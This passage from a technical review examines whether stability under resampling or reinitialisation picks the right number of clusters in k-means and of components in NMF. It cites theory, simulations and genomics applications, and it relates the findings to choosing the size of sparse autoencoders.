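With the unequal data, the instability fades gradually as the sample grows. By a normal approximation, a sample of 100 points produces the worse split about 26% of the time, so two samples split different intervals in about 38% of comparisons. This disagreement rate falls to about 4% with 1,000 points and is practically zero with 10,000. If the shares were 0.499 and 0.501, reaching 4% would take about 2.5 million points. With exactly equal shares, two samples disagree half the time, however large they are.

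Ben-David and colleagues distinguish two sources of instability. One is a tie for lowest risk on the full distribution, which no amount of data removes. The other is sampling noise, which makes the algorithm choose more or less at random among clusterings whose risks are too close to distinguish with the available data. This noise usually fades as samples grow. The intuition about arbitrary merges and splits relies on ties, but in the unequal example any instability comes from sampling noise. A stability test on a moderate sample could therefore correctly flag $K=3$ as unstable, but with a larger sample from the same source, $K=3$ would look stable.

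The stability method can also fail in the equal case. With $K=4$, the best solution splits each interval in half, and every other solution is much worse. So four clusters are perfectly stable, even though the data are perfectly symmetric and four is the wrong number.

### When ties cause instability

The theorem shows that a unique best solution is sufficient for stability. To conclude that stability indicates only uniqueness, we also need the converse, that tied best solutions always produce instability. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues proved this only for ties that come from a symmetry, a transformation of the data space that preserves distances and probabilities. For the two equal intervals, the symmetry is the reflection that sends $x$ to $16-x$.

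Their argument compares each sample with its mirror image. Both are equally likely, and because the risk depends only on distances and probabilities, a sample that leads to a split of the right interval has a mirror image that leads to a split of the left. Each answer therefore keeps a fixed share of the probability however large the sample, and two independent samples will often disagree. If there are $N$ tied solutions, and each is at least a distance $r$ from its own mirror image, the instability stays above

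$$\frac{0.81\,r}{2N^2}$$

For the two intervals, $r$ is 1/4 and $N$ is 2, so the bound is about 0.025. The actual instability approaches 0.125, because the solutions are 1/4 apart and two samples give different solutions half the time. The bound is loose, but it only has to be above zero.

A symmetry makes the clustering unstable only if it turns the best solution into a different one. The solutions for $K=2$ and $K=4$ are their own mirror images, so they remain stable.

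Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that any tie for the best solution causes instability, with or without a symmetry. In *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007) proved this for k-means when the data can take only finitely many values. In that setting, ideal k-means is stable if and only if the best solution is unique.

Hans Simon explained the argument in a pair of lectures the same year (Simon (2007), *Stability of Clustering*). Suppose $\mathcal{C}_1$ and $\mathcal{C}_2$ are tied. Let $\mu$ be the list of true probabilities of the possible data values, and let $f$ be the risk of $\mathcal{C}_2$ minus the risk of $\mathcal{C}_1$, as a function of those probabilities. A sample yields slightly different frequencies, $\mu+h$, where $h$ is random noise that shrinks as the sample grows. The algorithm picks $\mathcal{C}_1$ when $f(\mu+h)$ is positive and $\mathcal{C}_2$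 when it is negative. Since $f(\mu)=0$, its choice depends on the noise.

For small $h$, $f$ is normally close to a linear function of $h$, so $h$ and $-h$ give it opposite signs. The noise is roughly as likely to be $h$ as $-h$, so each clustering is chosen about half the time.

The difficult case is a tie where the linear part is zero. The quadratic part then determines which clustering the algorithm chooses, and it has the same sign for $h$ and $-h$. If it were positive in every direction, the algorithm would choose $\mathcal{C}_1$ on every large sample and so be stable despite the tie. Simon rules this out for k-means by showing that whenever the quadratic part is positive for some noise, it is negative for other noise, so the algorithm keeps choosing each clustering some of the time. He conjectured that the same holds for a wider class of losses based on dissimilarities between pairs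 of points, but fully proved it only for some of them.

Even a tie can go unnoticed if the runs share too much data. Rakhlin and Caponnetto (2006), in a different paper also called *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, found that when several solutions are tied, replacing many fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ points leaves the result essentially unchanged in large samples, while changes of order $\sqrt{n}$ can switch it. For example, with 10,000 points from the two equal intervals, replacing ten points flips the choice of interval only about 1% of the time, whereas drawing a fresh sample flips it half the time. In large datasets, the 80% subsamples that Ben-Hur and colleagues used differ by far more than $\sqrt{n}$ points, because a fifth of the points in each are missing from the other. Rakhlin and Caponnetto add that in small datasets, changes of order $\sqrt{n}$ are hard to tell apart from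 much smaller ones, which makes the rule questionable there.

They also say that the rule amounts to choosing a $K$ for which the best solution is unique. Uniqueness usually doesn't identify the correct $K$, because exact ties mostly come from exact symmetries, which natural data seldom have. Von Luxburg concludes that, given a large sample, ideal k-means will usually be stable for every $K$, and calls this interpretation "distressing".

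### Stable clusters in data that have none

K-means can be perfectly stable on data that has no clusters. If the data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the best solution for any $K$ cuts the interval into $K$ equal pieces, with a risk of $1/(12K^2)$. No other solution has a risk this low, so k-means is stable for every $K$.

The same holds for other distributions besides the flat one. Kieffer (1983), in *Uniqueness of locally optimal quantizer for log-concave density*, studied the same problem in signal coding, where the aim is to replace a continuous signal with a fixed number of values while minimising the average error. He proved that if the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution, only one set of values is even locally optimal for any given number of values. For a standard normal distribution and $K=2$, the centres lie at about −0.80 and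 0.80, so the boundary between the "clusters" runs through the mean, where the data are densest.

Kieffer's result is also relevant to the objection that k-means in practice gets stuck in local optima. On this distribution the only local optimum is the global one, and he showed that the standard alternating procedure can find it. With enough data, different random starts should therefore split the single bell curve into the same two halves.

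Ties occur more easily in more dimensions. A perfectly round cloud in the plane has infinitely many equally good solutions for $K=2$, one for each line through its middle, and k-means will pick a different one each time. But if we stretch the cloud slightly in one direction, the tie disappears, because the best cut is now the one perpendicular to the long axis.

This helps to explain why Ben-Hur and colleagues reported that their method could detect a lack of structure. They tested it on 208 points spread evenly in a cube and saw wide disagreement at every $K$. A cube has three equivalent ways to be cut in half, and 208 points leave plenty of sampling noise, so disagreement is what one would expect. Many points on a line, or in a box with unequal sides, could have given a stable answer with just as little structure. (Their hierarchical method does not minimise a risk, so the theorem does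 not strictly apply to it.)

Ben-David and colleagues point out that an algorithm that ignores its input and always returns the same clustering is stable on every distribution. This includes any method run with $K=1$, since every run puts all points in one group. Researchers avoid this case by starting the search at $K=2$, but an algorithm can be insensitive to the data in less obvious ways, and that would also raise its stability score.

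### Why supervised learning does not have this problem

Part of the appeal of stability came from supervised learning, where an algorithm learns from examples with known labels and stability does say something about accuracy. Lange and colleagues start from this case. Train one classifier, $f_S$, on a sample $S$ and another, $f_{S'}$, on an independent sample $S'$ with points $x'_i$ and labels $y'_i$. If $f_S$ gets a point in $S'$ wrong, then either the two classifiers disagree on it or $f_{S'}$ gets it wrong too. It follows that

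$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{f_S(x'_i)\neq y'_i\}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{f_S(x'_i)\neq f_{S'}(x'_i)\}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{f_{S'}(x'_i)\neq y'_i\}$$

The first classifier's error on data it has not seen is at most the disagreement between the two classifiers, which measures instability, plus the second classifier's error on its own training data. If the classifiers disagree on 3% of the points and the second has a training error of 5%, the first has an error of at most 8% on new data.

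In supervised learning, stability is informative only together with the training error. A spam filter that marks every message as legitimate is perfectly stable, but its errors can be counted using the labels. Clustering has no labels, so we can measure stability but not training error. The k-means risk is a poor substitute because it falls as $K$ rises, so we can't use it to tell that a $K$ is wrong.

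Ties also matter less in supervised learning. If two spam filters each misclassify 2% of messages, a user who cares only about the error rate has no reason to prefer one, even if they make different mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues consider this the fundamental difference between supervised learning and clustering. People who cluster data want to look at the clusters. For the equal intervals, (2, 13, 15) and (1, 3, 14) have the same risk, but a researcher who reads the clusters as real groups would conclude from the first that the large values fall into two groups, and from the second that the small values do.

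## When does stability find the right number of clusters?

Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006 that ideal k-means is stable for almost every $K$, yet researchers who choose $K$ by stability often get sensible answers. In practice, samples are finite and k-means stops at local optima. Both departures from the theorem's setting help, mainly by making k-means unstable when $K$ is too large.

### How fast instability disappears

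Instability can go to zero for every $K$ and still get there at different speeds, as Shamir and Tishby pointed out in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*. It usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a number that settles at a constant, and this constant depends on $K$. Shamir and Tishby (2010), in *Stability and model selection in k-means clustering*, derived the constant, taking the distance between two clusterings to be the share of points that change cluster:

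$$\mathrm{RInstab}(K)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sum_{i<j}\int_{F_{ij}} p(x)\,\frac{\Psi_{ij}(x)}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|}\,dx$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the centres that k-means approaches in large samples, and $F_{ij}$ is the boundary between their clusters. The other terms describe what happens when a new sample moves that boundary slightly:

- $p(x)$ is the density of the data at a point $x$ on the boundary. A boundary that shifts inside a dense region takes many points with it, while one in an empty gap takes none.
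- $\Psi_{ij}(x)$ measures how strongly the random movement of the two centres affects the boundary at $x$. It grows with the spread of the data inside the clusters. It also grows when the risk is nearly flat around the solution, because small changes in the data then move the centres a long way.
- $\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|$ is the distance between the centres. The closer they are, the more the boundary tilts when they move.

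In the example with two unequal intervals, 45% of the data is spread evenly over [0, 4] and 55% over [12, 16]. With $K=3$, the best solution cuts the right interval at 14. This cut varies between samples with a standard deviation of about $1.56/\sqrt{n}$, so the cuts from two samples are about $1.76/\sqrt{n}$ apart on average. The density there is 0.55/4, or about 0.14, so a fraction of about $0.24/\sqrt{n}$ of the points changes cluster. With $K=4$ there is a second cut at 2, and with $K=2$ the only boundary lies in the empty gap between the intervals.

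| $K$ | Rescaled instability | Points that change cluster, $n$ = 10,000 | Points that change cluster, $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 24 (0.24%) | 240 (0.024%) |
| 4 | 0.46 | 46 (0.46%) | 460 (0.046%) |

The 2006 theorem implies that all three values of $K$ are stable here, but the correct one is still the most stable at every sample size. As the sample grows, the share of points that change cluster shrinks but the number of such points rises, so the differences in stability remain detectable.

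Multiplying every score by the same $\sqrt{n}$ cannot change which $K$ scores best on a given dataset, so rescaling helps with the proof but doesn't give researchers a new way to choose $K$. It also gives them no rule for rejecting every $K$. A single bell curve cut in half at its mean has a rescaled instability of about 0.75, which reflects how many points lie near the cut. But anyone who searches from $K=2$ upwards and keeps the lowest score will still report at least two clusters.

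Shamir and Tishby also bounded the chance of wrongly ranking two values of $K$ by stability when using a single pair of samples. In large samples, this chance is at most about 14% if one value is 100 times as unstable as the other, and at most 2% if it is 1,000 times as unstable. Averaging over several pairs should make errors less likely. They stress that the bound applies to finding the most stable $K$, which may not be a good choice in any other sense.

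For one simple dataset, they had already proved in 2007 that the most stable $K$ is also the right one. Three bell-shaped clouds lie on a line at equal spacing, and the leftmost has two thirds of the data. With the clouds eight standard deviations apart, the instability is at most about $0.0004/\sqrt{n}$ for $K=3$, and at least $0.019/\sqrt{n}$ for $K=2$ and $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ for $K=4$ (ignoring terms that vanish in large samples). Four clusters are unstable because one boundary runs through the middle of the big cloud. Two clusters are less stable than three because merging the small clouds puts their shared centre halfway between them, which pulls the boundary to within two standard deviations of the middle cloud's centre. In simulations with 32 to about four million points, the ratios between the three instabilities stayed roughly constant, and the method did not fail more often as the sample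 grew.

Stability can also favor two clusters when there are three. Shamir and Tishby simulated three separate clouds of points in a plane, with one farther from the other two, and found that $K=2$ was the most stable. They don't consider this unreasonable, since the two closer clouds form a looser group, but someone looking for the finest real division would get the wrong number.

More clusters also mean more boundary, so instability tends to rise with $K$ even when a larger $K$ is just as well supported. Their two-dimensional example is a square divided into 4 or 16 equal cells, with few points along the cell edges in either case. Going from 4 to 16 cells raises their lower bound on rescaled instability about fourfold and their upper bound about twelvefold. Collecting more data for the larger $K$ does not remove this tendency.

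These results also leave open how large a sample has to be. For any sample size, Shamir and Tishby can construct data on which k-means with $K=3$ eventually becomes stable as the sample grows. But at that size or some larger one, the clusterings from two samples have at least a one-in-three chance of disagreeing on more than a quarter of the points. They call the construction highly artificial. The nearly balanced intervals, which needed millions of points to settle, show a milder version of the problem.

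### Boundaries in dense regions

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008), in *Relating clustering stability to properties of cluster boundaries*, linked instability to dense boundaries by a different route. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the boundaries found on a sample lie within a distance $\gamma$ of the best boundaries $B$. Let $T_\gamma(B)$ be the tube of width $\gamma$ around $B$. Von Luxburg gives their bound as:

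$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n)\le 2\delta+P\big(T_\gamma(B)\big)$$

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the boundaries from two samples both lie inside the tube, so only points in the tube can change cluster. If instability is high even though the boundaries barely differ between samples, many points must lie close to them.

A stable clustering does not always have its boundaries in sparse regions. Ben-David and von Luxburg give examples where the boundary runs through a dense region but the result is stable, because the centres vary along the boundary and so hardly move it. Von Luxburg finds these examples rather artificial and expects stable clusterings to have their boundaries in sparse regions in practice. Even if she is right, a boundary in a sparse region can separate groups of clusters as well as single clusters.

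### Jitter and jumps

So far the instability has come from what von Luxburg calls jitter, small shifts of one solution from sample to sample. K-means can also jump, with different runs ending in different local optima. She points out that the method's original intuition, with its arbitrary merges and splits, was about jumps.

With the unequal intervals, jumps can cause much more instability than jitter. If k-means with $K=3$ starts with two centres in the left interval and one in the right, it ends with centres at (1, 3, 14). This is the worse of the two splits, but k-means cannot move a centre across the gap, even with more data. If half of all runs start this way, two runs disagree half the time. When they disagree, they label half of the points differently, even after the best renaming of the clusters. The instability from jumps is thus about 0.25 at any sample size, whereas jitter contributes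 0.0024 at 10,000 points.

In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) proved that, for two bell-shaped clouds on a line and unlimited data, k-means can be stable with two clusters and unstable with three. With $K=2$, they place the clouds seven standard deviations apart and start one centre within 2.5 standard deviations of each mean. Each centre stays near its own cloud, so every run gives essentially the same answer. With $K=3$, they place the clouds 14.5 standard deviations apart and start two centres near one cloud and one near the other. The centres again stay with the clouds they started in. If each cloud is equally likely to get the extra centre, about half of the runs split one cloud and half split the other.

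The even split is an assumption about how the runs start. They proved that k-means preserves the starting arrangement, so the instability at $K=3$ depends on a starting method that places the extra centre differently across runs.

The method must also put at least one centre in every real cluster. Picking random data points as centres usually fails to do this unless there are very few clusters. Bubeck and colleagues analyse an alternative that begins with more candidate centres than necessary, runs one step of k-means, and drops the candidates with few points. It then picks one of the remaining candidates at random and keeps adding the candidate farthest from those already chosen. If the clusters are far enough apart, this very probably puts a centre in every cluster before putting a second in any.

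Their simulations tested which source of variation is more useful for choosing $K$. They drew 100 points from mixtures of four or ten clouds and compared three procedures for $K$ from 2 to 10: changing only the starting centres, changing only the sample, and changing both. With four clouds of equal weight, all three procedures found the right number. With four unequal clouds, or ten clouds in ten dimensions, instability had a clear minimum near the right number only when the starting centres varied, and changing the sample as well gave no further advantage. This gives some support to SAE studies that vary only the seed, but the clustering result depends on centres being unable to leave their clusters, and nobody has shown that latents are similarly confined.

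Researchers commonly run k-means many times and keep the best solution, but the evidence is mixed on whether this prevents jumps. Bubeck and colleagues found that keeping the best of 50 runs changed their results little, though they had expected restarts to make every $K$ look more stable. By contrast, Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, seldom saw jumps with a good starting method and many restarts, even when $K$ was too large. They think jitter is the main source of instability in practice. The two groups used different data and perturbed it differently, so it's hard to say how general either finding is.

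### Too many clusters and too few

Jitter and jumps both make the clustering less stable when $K$ is too large. The extra boundary must cut through a real cluster, where the data are dense, and the extra centre may land in a different cluster each time. Neither argument applies in the same way when $K$ is too small. Boundaries between merged clusters can still run through gaps, so there may be little jitter. With fewer centres than clusters, the centres no longer stay where they started, and their final positions are hard to predict.

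In an example from von Luxburg, three round clouds of points lie at the bottom left, top left and top right of a rectangle that is taller than it is wide. If the clouds hold equal shares of the data, k-means with $K=2$ nearly always merges the top two. If the top right cloud holds 60% of the data and the others 20% each, k-means sometimes merges the top two and sometimes the left two. A stability test would therefore reject $K=2$ only for the second dataset, even though both datasets have three clusters.

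She concludes that results tend to be unstable when $K$ is too large and stable when it is correct, but can be either when it is too small. This is a conjecture for well-separated, roughly round clusters, because the proofs for real k-means cover only the simple case above. A stability test is therefore better evidence against a large $K$ than for a small one, which fits Ben-Hur and colleagues' rule of taking the largest $K$ that is still stable.

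Von Luxburg also limits these conclusions to data with about 10 clusters, rather than about 100, and to values of $K$ of the same order. With many clusters, one misplaced boundary affects only a tiny share of the points, so other influences can outweigh it. Suppose there are 100 equal clusters and we ask for 101. If two runs split different clusters, they disagree on only about 1% of the points, compared with half of them in the interval example. The starting method is also more likely to miss a cluster when there are many. If it does, the centres may move between clusters, and the argument for stability at the correct $K$ fails too.

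Even when there are few clusters, choosing a $K$ far above the true number makes the results unpredictable because, as Bubeck and colleagues note, some centres then start on outliers. As $K$ approaches the number of data points, stability returns, because nearly every point has a cluster to itself. Instability must therefore peak somewhere in between, but Bubeck and colleagues could not determine where. Von Luxburg considers the restriction to about 10 clusters severe. She adds that other ways of choosing $K$ have similar limits, and that whether a dataset has 100 clusters or 105 is a very difficult and fairly useless question. SAEs have thousands of latents, which puts them far outside the range she describes.

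### Theorems and tests of the selection rule

Statisticians have also tried to prove that choosing the most stable $K$ is consistent, meaning that the chance of finding the true number of clusters approaches one as the sample grows. In *Consistent selection of the number of clusters via crossvalidation*, Wang (2010) proposes choosing the $K$ with the lowest instability, estimated by cross-validation, for any clustering algorithm. In *Selection of the number of clusters via the bootstrap method*, Fang and Wang instead estimate instability with the bootstrap, which creates new samples by drawing from the original data with replacement, and support this version with simulations and real examples.

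No consistency theorem of this kind can apply to all data, because in Shamir and Tishby's example the data form three clouds but the most stable number of clusters is two. A proof must therefore assume, in some form, that the true $K$ is eventually the most stable. Researchers with unlabelled data cannot check this assumption, which is most of what they want to learn from stability.

In *A cautionary note on using internal cross validation to select the number of clusters*, Krieger and Green (1999) tested a rule much like the one Lange and colleagues later proposed. It gives each point in one half of the data the label of the nearest cluster centre from the other half. On synthetic data, the rule failed to identify the right number of clusters, particularly with large samples and strongly correlated variables.

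Consensus clustering, which is popular in genomics, has a related weakness. It clusters many subsamples and records how often each pair of points ends up together. If most pairs are together almost always or almost never, researchers take the clusters to be real. Şenbabaoğlu, Michailidis and Li (2014), in *Critical limitations of consensus clustering in class discovery*, applied the method to simulated data with a single peak and no clusters. It still divided the data into the requested number of groups, and the groups looked stable. They recommend comparing the results with those from structureless data that have the same correlations between genes as the real data. This is stricter than shuffling each variable separately, because shuffling destroys the correlations that can make an arbitrary cut repeatable.

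### Looking for stable clusters inside clusters

Mourer and colleagues try to fix the method's failure to detect when $K$ is too small by changing the definition of a good clustering. The clustering should be stable, and none of its clusters should have a stable partition into smaller clusters. If we merge two real clusters, the result may be stable, but clustering the merged group again will reliably separate them. The new definition also rules out $K=1$, which is always stable, whenever the data contain real clusters.

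Their score, Stadion, is the difference between two stabilities:

$$\mathrm{Stadion}(K)=\mathrm{Stab}_B(K)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,\mathrm{Stab}_W(k)$$

$\mathrm{Stab}_B$ measures how well the original clustering agrees with a new clustering of the data after random noise is added. For $\mathrm{Stab}_W(k)$, the method divides the $N_k$ points in cluster $k$ (out of $N$ in total) into 2 to 10 parts, tests the stability of each division in the same way, and averages the results. It repeats both calculations at increasing levels of noise, up to the level at which $K=1$ scores best, and uses either the highest or the average difference.

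Adding noise differs from resampling because it moves individual points across the boundaries. In the unequal intervals, shifting each point randomly by up to 0.5 in either direction moves about 3% of the points across the cut when $K=3$, and this share does not shrink as the sample grows. When $K=2$, no point crosses the gap. The noise test therefore measures almost directly how much data lies near the boundaries.

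One dataset had three clusters, two of them close together. At moderate noise, dividing it into one, two or three clusters was perfectly stable, but dividing it into four or more was not. The groups found with $K=1$ and $K=2$ could be stably divided further, so the score correctly selected $K=3$. On five datasets without clusters, including evenly filled cubes and single bell-shaped clouds, it selected $K=1$ every time.

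Mourer and colleagues also compared selection methods on 73 artificial datasets, chosen so that the clustering algorithms could find good solutions. The table gives some of their k-means results. They ranked each method by how closely its chosen clustering matched the true one, so a lower average rank is better.

| Method | Uses stability | Found the true $K$ (of 73) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
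| Stadion, highest difference | Yes | 50 | 6.02 |
| Stadion, without refitting the centres | Yes | 56 | 6.13 |
| Wemmert-Gançarski index | No | 53 | 6.62 |
| Silhouette | No | 46 | 7.51 |
| Lange and colleagues | Yes | 45 | 7.93 |
| Gap statistic | No | 26 | 10.38 |
| Ben-Hur and colleagues | Yes | 20 | 10.99 |

The repair clearly improves on the two older stability methods. It does just slightly better than the Wemmert-Gançarski index, which uses only distances between points and clusters, so the benchmark does not show that stability is necessary for choosing $K$ well.

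Finding the true $K$ is also an imperfect measure of success. On one dataset with four clusters, k-means with $K=4$ split the largest cluster and merged two small ones. The older stability methods selected $K=4$, which counted as correct, although the resulting clusters matched the real groups worse than those for $K=2$, 3 or 5. Stadion selected $K=3$, which gave the best match.

The older methods chose the wrong number of clusters in a simpler case, two correlated bell-shaped clouds that k-means separates almost perfectly with $K=2$. Ben-Hur and colleagues' method chose six clusters and Lange and colleagues' chose four, whatever starting method Mourer and colleagues used. With added noise, only $K=2$ was stable. Mourer and colleagues attribute the older methods' failure to resampling, which barely moves the cluster boundaries when the dataset is reasonably large. This explanation is hard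 to reconcile with Shamir and Tishby's result that differences between values of $K$ remain detectable in large samples. The shape of the clouds may also have contributed, since correlated clouds are elongated and von Luxburg warns that choosing $K$ by the stability of k-means fails for very elongated clusters.

Stadion still requires choosing how much noise to add, because enough noise will merge any two clusters. Using a range of noise levels makes the choice less arbitrary but does not remove it. The score also relies on the algorithm cutting through dense regions when it splits a cluster that has no structure, which k-means does but some other methods do not. When $K$ is large relative to the number of data points, slight noise can drastically change small clusters, and Mourer and colleagues advise against using the score in that case.

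## What happened when stability was used to choose other decompositions?

A clustering puts each data point in one group, whereas an SAE describes each activation as a combination of parts. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and variational autoencoders also describe data as combinations, and researchers have used stability to choose settings for both. Biologists use NMF to break gene and mutation data into parts, and machine-learning researchers have trained variational autoencoders to find the separate factors in images, such as colour and position. In both fields, some of the data came with known answers.

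### Sorting tumours into classes

NMF approximates a table of non-negative numbers $X$ by the product of two smaller non-negative tables:

$$X \approx DA$$

The $K$ columns of $D$ are the parts, and each column of $A$ lists how much of each part goes into one column of $X$. In SAE terms, $D$ is the dictionary and $A$ holds the activations of the latents. But $K$ is usually a few dozen at most, and the basic method doesn't limit how many parts can be active at once. NMF usually starts from random numbers, so it can end at different solutions. Its error also falls as $K$ rises, so researchers face much the same choice as with SAEs.

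Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, proposed choosing $K$ by how consistently NMF sorts samples into classes. They used measurements of the activity of thousands of genes in tumour samples. They ran NMF from 20 to 100 random starts and, after each run, put every sample in the class of its largest part. Then, as in consensus clustering, they calculated the share of runs that put each pair of samples in the same class.

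To get a single score, Brunet and colleagues subtracted each share from 1 to get a distance, and built a tree by repeatedly joining the closest groups of samples. They computed the correlation between the original distances and the heights at which the tree joins each pair. This correlation, called the cophenetic correlation coefficient, equals 1 when all runs agree. They increased $K$ and chose the value at which the coefficient began to fall. Like Ben-Hur and colleagues' rule for clusters, this favours the largest $K$ that is still stable.

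Brunet and colleagues tried the stability rule on 38 leukaemia samples of three known types: myeloid, T-cell and B-cell. NMF was stable with two, three and four classes and less so with five. With three classes it recovered the known types almost perfectly. With four it also split the B-cell samples in two, and they wrote that the biological significance of the extra class was unclear. The rule therefore chose one more class than the number of known types, and the stability score could not be used to tell whether the extra class was real.

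For 34 childhood brain tumours, the runs agreed when sorting them into two, three or five classes, but not four. One of the five classes contained seven of the nine tumours of a known rare subtype, and two other clustering methods had failed to separate that subtype. This result is less impressive because Brunet and colleagues had chosen their version of NMF after seeing that a simpler version missed a known subclass in the same data.

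The number of classes that stability favoured also depended on the algorithm. In a third dataset, with 34 samples of four known tissue types, self-organising maps (an older clustering method) were most stable with three classes, because they consistently merged normal tissue with one type of tumour. On the same data and with the same stability measure, NMF gave strong support for four classes and misplaced only two samples. A researcher who had used only self-organising maps would have confidently reported the wrong number.

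The cophenetic coefficient can also stay high when runs disagree. When Brunet and colleagues used self-organising maps to sort leukaemia samples into two classes, about 70% of runs grouped the T-cell samples with the B-cell samples, and about 30% grouped them with the myeloid ones. If samples of each type always stayed together (11 myeloid, 8 T-cell and 19 B-cell), two runs would group all eight T-cell samples differently 42% of the time, but the coefficient would still be about 0.98.

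*Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* objects to the method for a different reason. A factorisation with two parts can produce four classes of samples, since a sample may contain either part alone, both or neither. Sorting each sample by its largest part reduces these to two classes, so the score measures how well $K$ parts sort the samples into $K$ classes, not whether $K$ is the right number of parts. The objection would apply even more strongly to SAEs, where dozens of latents fire on the same input.

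### Comparing the parts themselves

Stability-driven NMF avoids this problem by comparing the parts directly. *Stability-driven nonnegative matrix factorization to interpret spatial gene expression* (2016) introduced the method for images showing where genes are active in fruit-fly embryos. It selected 21 patterns, which the authors found comparable to an experimental map of which embryo regions develop into which tissues. Networks built from some of these patterns reproduced 10 of the 11 links in a well-studied gene network. This is good evidence that the patterns are biologically useful, but it doesn't show that 20 or 25 patterns would have done worse.

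Cahill, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions*, applied the method to 4,345 genes measured throughout the mouse brain. For each $K$ from 8 to 30, they resampled the data with replacement 100 times and factorised each sample. Their instability score is one minus the average PW-MCC over all pairs of runs, with correlations instead of cosines, so the score is the closest precedent for what Song and colleagues propose for SAEs.

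The lowest instability was 0.02, at $K=11$, compared with 0.14 at $K=30$. Reconstruction was better at $K=30$, where the average correlation between measured and rebuilt images was 0.69, compared with 0.62 at $K=11$. Ten of the eleven patterns resembled single brain regions or combinations of neighbouring ones. Cahill and colleagues attributed the eleventh, which was spread throughout the brain, to noise in the measurements. Noise that affects every sample in a similar way also recurs, so a pattern can be reproducible without describing the brain.

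It is hard to say whether 11 was right. The standard brain atlas has 12 regions at its coarsest level and 868 in all, and several patterns crossed its boundaries. Cahill and colleagues took the matches as confirmation and the mismatches as signs of a different organisation based on gene activity. Both readings are reasonable, but together they leave few results that would have counted against the chosen $K$. The search also started at 8, so it would have missed any smaller number that was more stable.

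Their experiment also shows that measured instability depends heavily on what changes between runs. When they changed only the random start, instability near the chosen $K$ fell to about one part in a billion. Most SAE studies use this kind of test, which would have found almost no instability to compare here. In Bubeck and colleagues' simulations with k-means, by contrast, changing the starting centres was more informative than changing the data. Whether it is useful to vary only the random start seems to depend on how easily the training method gets stuck in local optima.

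### Counting the causes of mutations

Cancer genomics offers much better tests, because researchers can simulate tumours for which the correct decomposition is known. Tobacco smoke, sunlight and faulty DNA repair each leave a characteristic mix of mutations, called a mutational signature. A common scheme sorts single-letter changes in DNA into 96 categories, by the change and the letters on either side. NMF splits a table of mutation counts into signatures and the amount of each signature in each tumour. Researchers rarely know in advance how many signatures to look for.

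Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*, describe a widely applicable tool that chooses the number by combining stability with reconstruction. For every $K$ in a range, it works as follows:

1. It makes 100 randomly perturbed copies of the table, to imitate the chance variation in mutation counts, and factorises each one.
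2. It groups the resulting signatures into $K$ clusters, with one signature from each run in every cluster, and averages each cluster to get a consensus signature.
3. It scores the stability of each signature by the silhouette of its cluster. For one member of a cluster, this is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster.
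4. It rejects this $K$ if the average stability is 0.80 or less, or if any signature falls below 0.20.

The tool starts from the largest remaining $K$ and looks for the smallest whose reconstruction errors are not significantly worse. It therefore uses stability only to rule out candidates, and reconstruction error to choose among the rest. The thresholds are for whole genomes, and looser ones are recommended for smaller datasets.

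The silhouette depends on how far apart different signatures are, as well as on how repeatable each one is. If the copies of a signature lie 0.05 apart on average and the nearest other signature is 0.5 away, the silhouette is 0.9. If the nearest other signature is only 0.08 away, the silhouette falls to about 0.38, even though the copies agree just as closely. The tool can therefore reject a $K$ because two real signatures are similar. This would be a serious drawback for SAEs, where related concepts often have similar directions.

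Islam and colleagues compared their tool with 13 others on more than 60,000 synthetic genomes containing between 3 and 39 known signatures. They counted a signature as found if its cosine similarity to a true one was at least 0.90. This is a strict cut-off, because two random non-negative signatures have an average similarity of about 0.75. They scored each tool on F1, which combines the share of true signatures found with the share of reported signatures that are true. On the hardest noiseless data, with 25 or more signatures, their tool scored about 0.90 and every other tool scored below 0.80.

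The ranking is weaker evidence about stability than it seems, because the tools also differ in how they factorise the table. Islam and colleagues could separate the effect of factorisation from the effect of choosing the number of signatures by telling most of the tools the true number. Their own tool did about equally well with and without this number, so its selection rule barely reduced its performance. But the same was true of several weaker tools, which suggests that much of their tool's advantage came from better factorisation.

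A test with noise is more informative about the choice of $K$. Islam and colleagues simulated 1,000 genomes with 30 true signatures and added increasing amounts of random noise. SignatureAnalyzer, which chooses $K$ with a Bayesian method that switches off unneeded signatures, reported 26 signatures without noise and 96 with 10% noise. About 91 of those 96 were false. SigProfilerExtractor found about 23 without noise and 22 with 10% noise, and it reported only three false signatures in total across 20 repetitions with 10% noise.

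The stability-based tool was clearly the better choice here, but it still missed about a quarter of the true signatures. Because nearly all its mistakes were omissions, it may suit someone who wants a list of trustworthy signatures, but it is a poor way to count them.

Fit-based rules have had similar trouble choosing the number of cell types. *Stability, not goodness-of-fit, selects the number of cell types* (2026) tested two such rules on 3,103 fruit-fly neurons with four known subtypes. Both rules penalise extra components, yet their scores kept improving up to 30 components, the largest number tried, because neurons of the same subtype also vary continuously. Part of the argument for stability in such cases is that the obvious alternatives do worse.

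When Islam and colleagues applied their tool to real cancers, they did not treat stability as enough to show that a signature was genuine. The tool found four new signatures, which they then looked for in other groups of patients. They found two of them again, and one of these, SBS92, was also nine times as common in the bladder cancers of people who had smoked as in those of people who had not. They did not find the other two again, and they classified one of those, SBS95, as a possible artefact.

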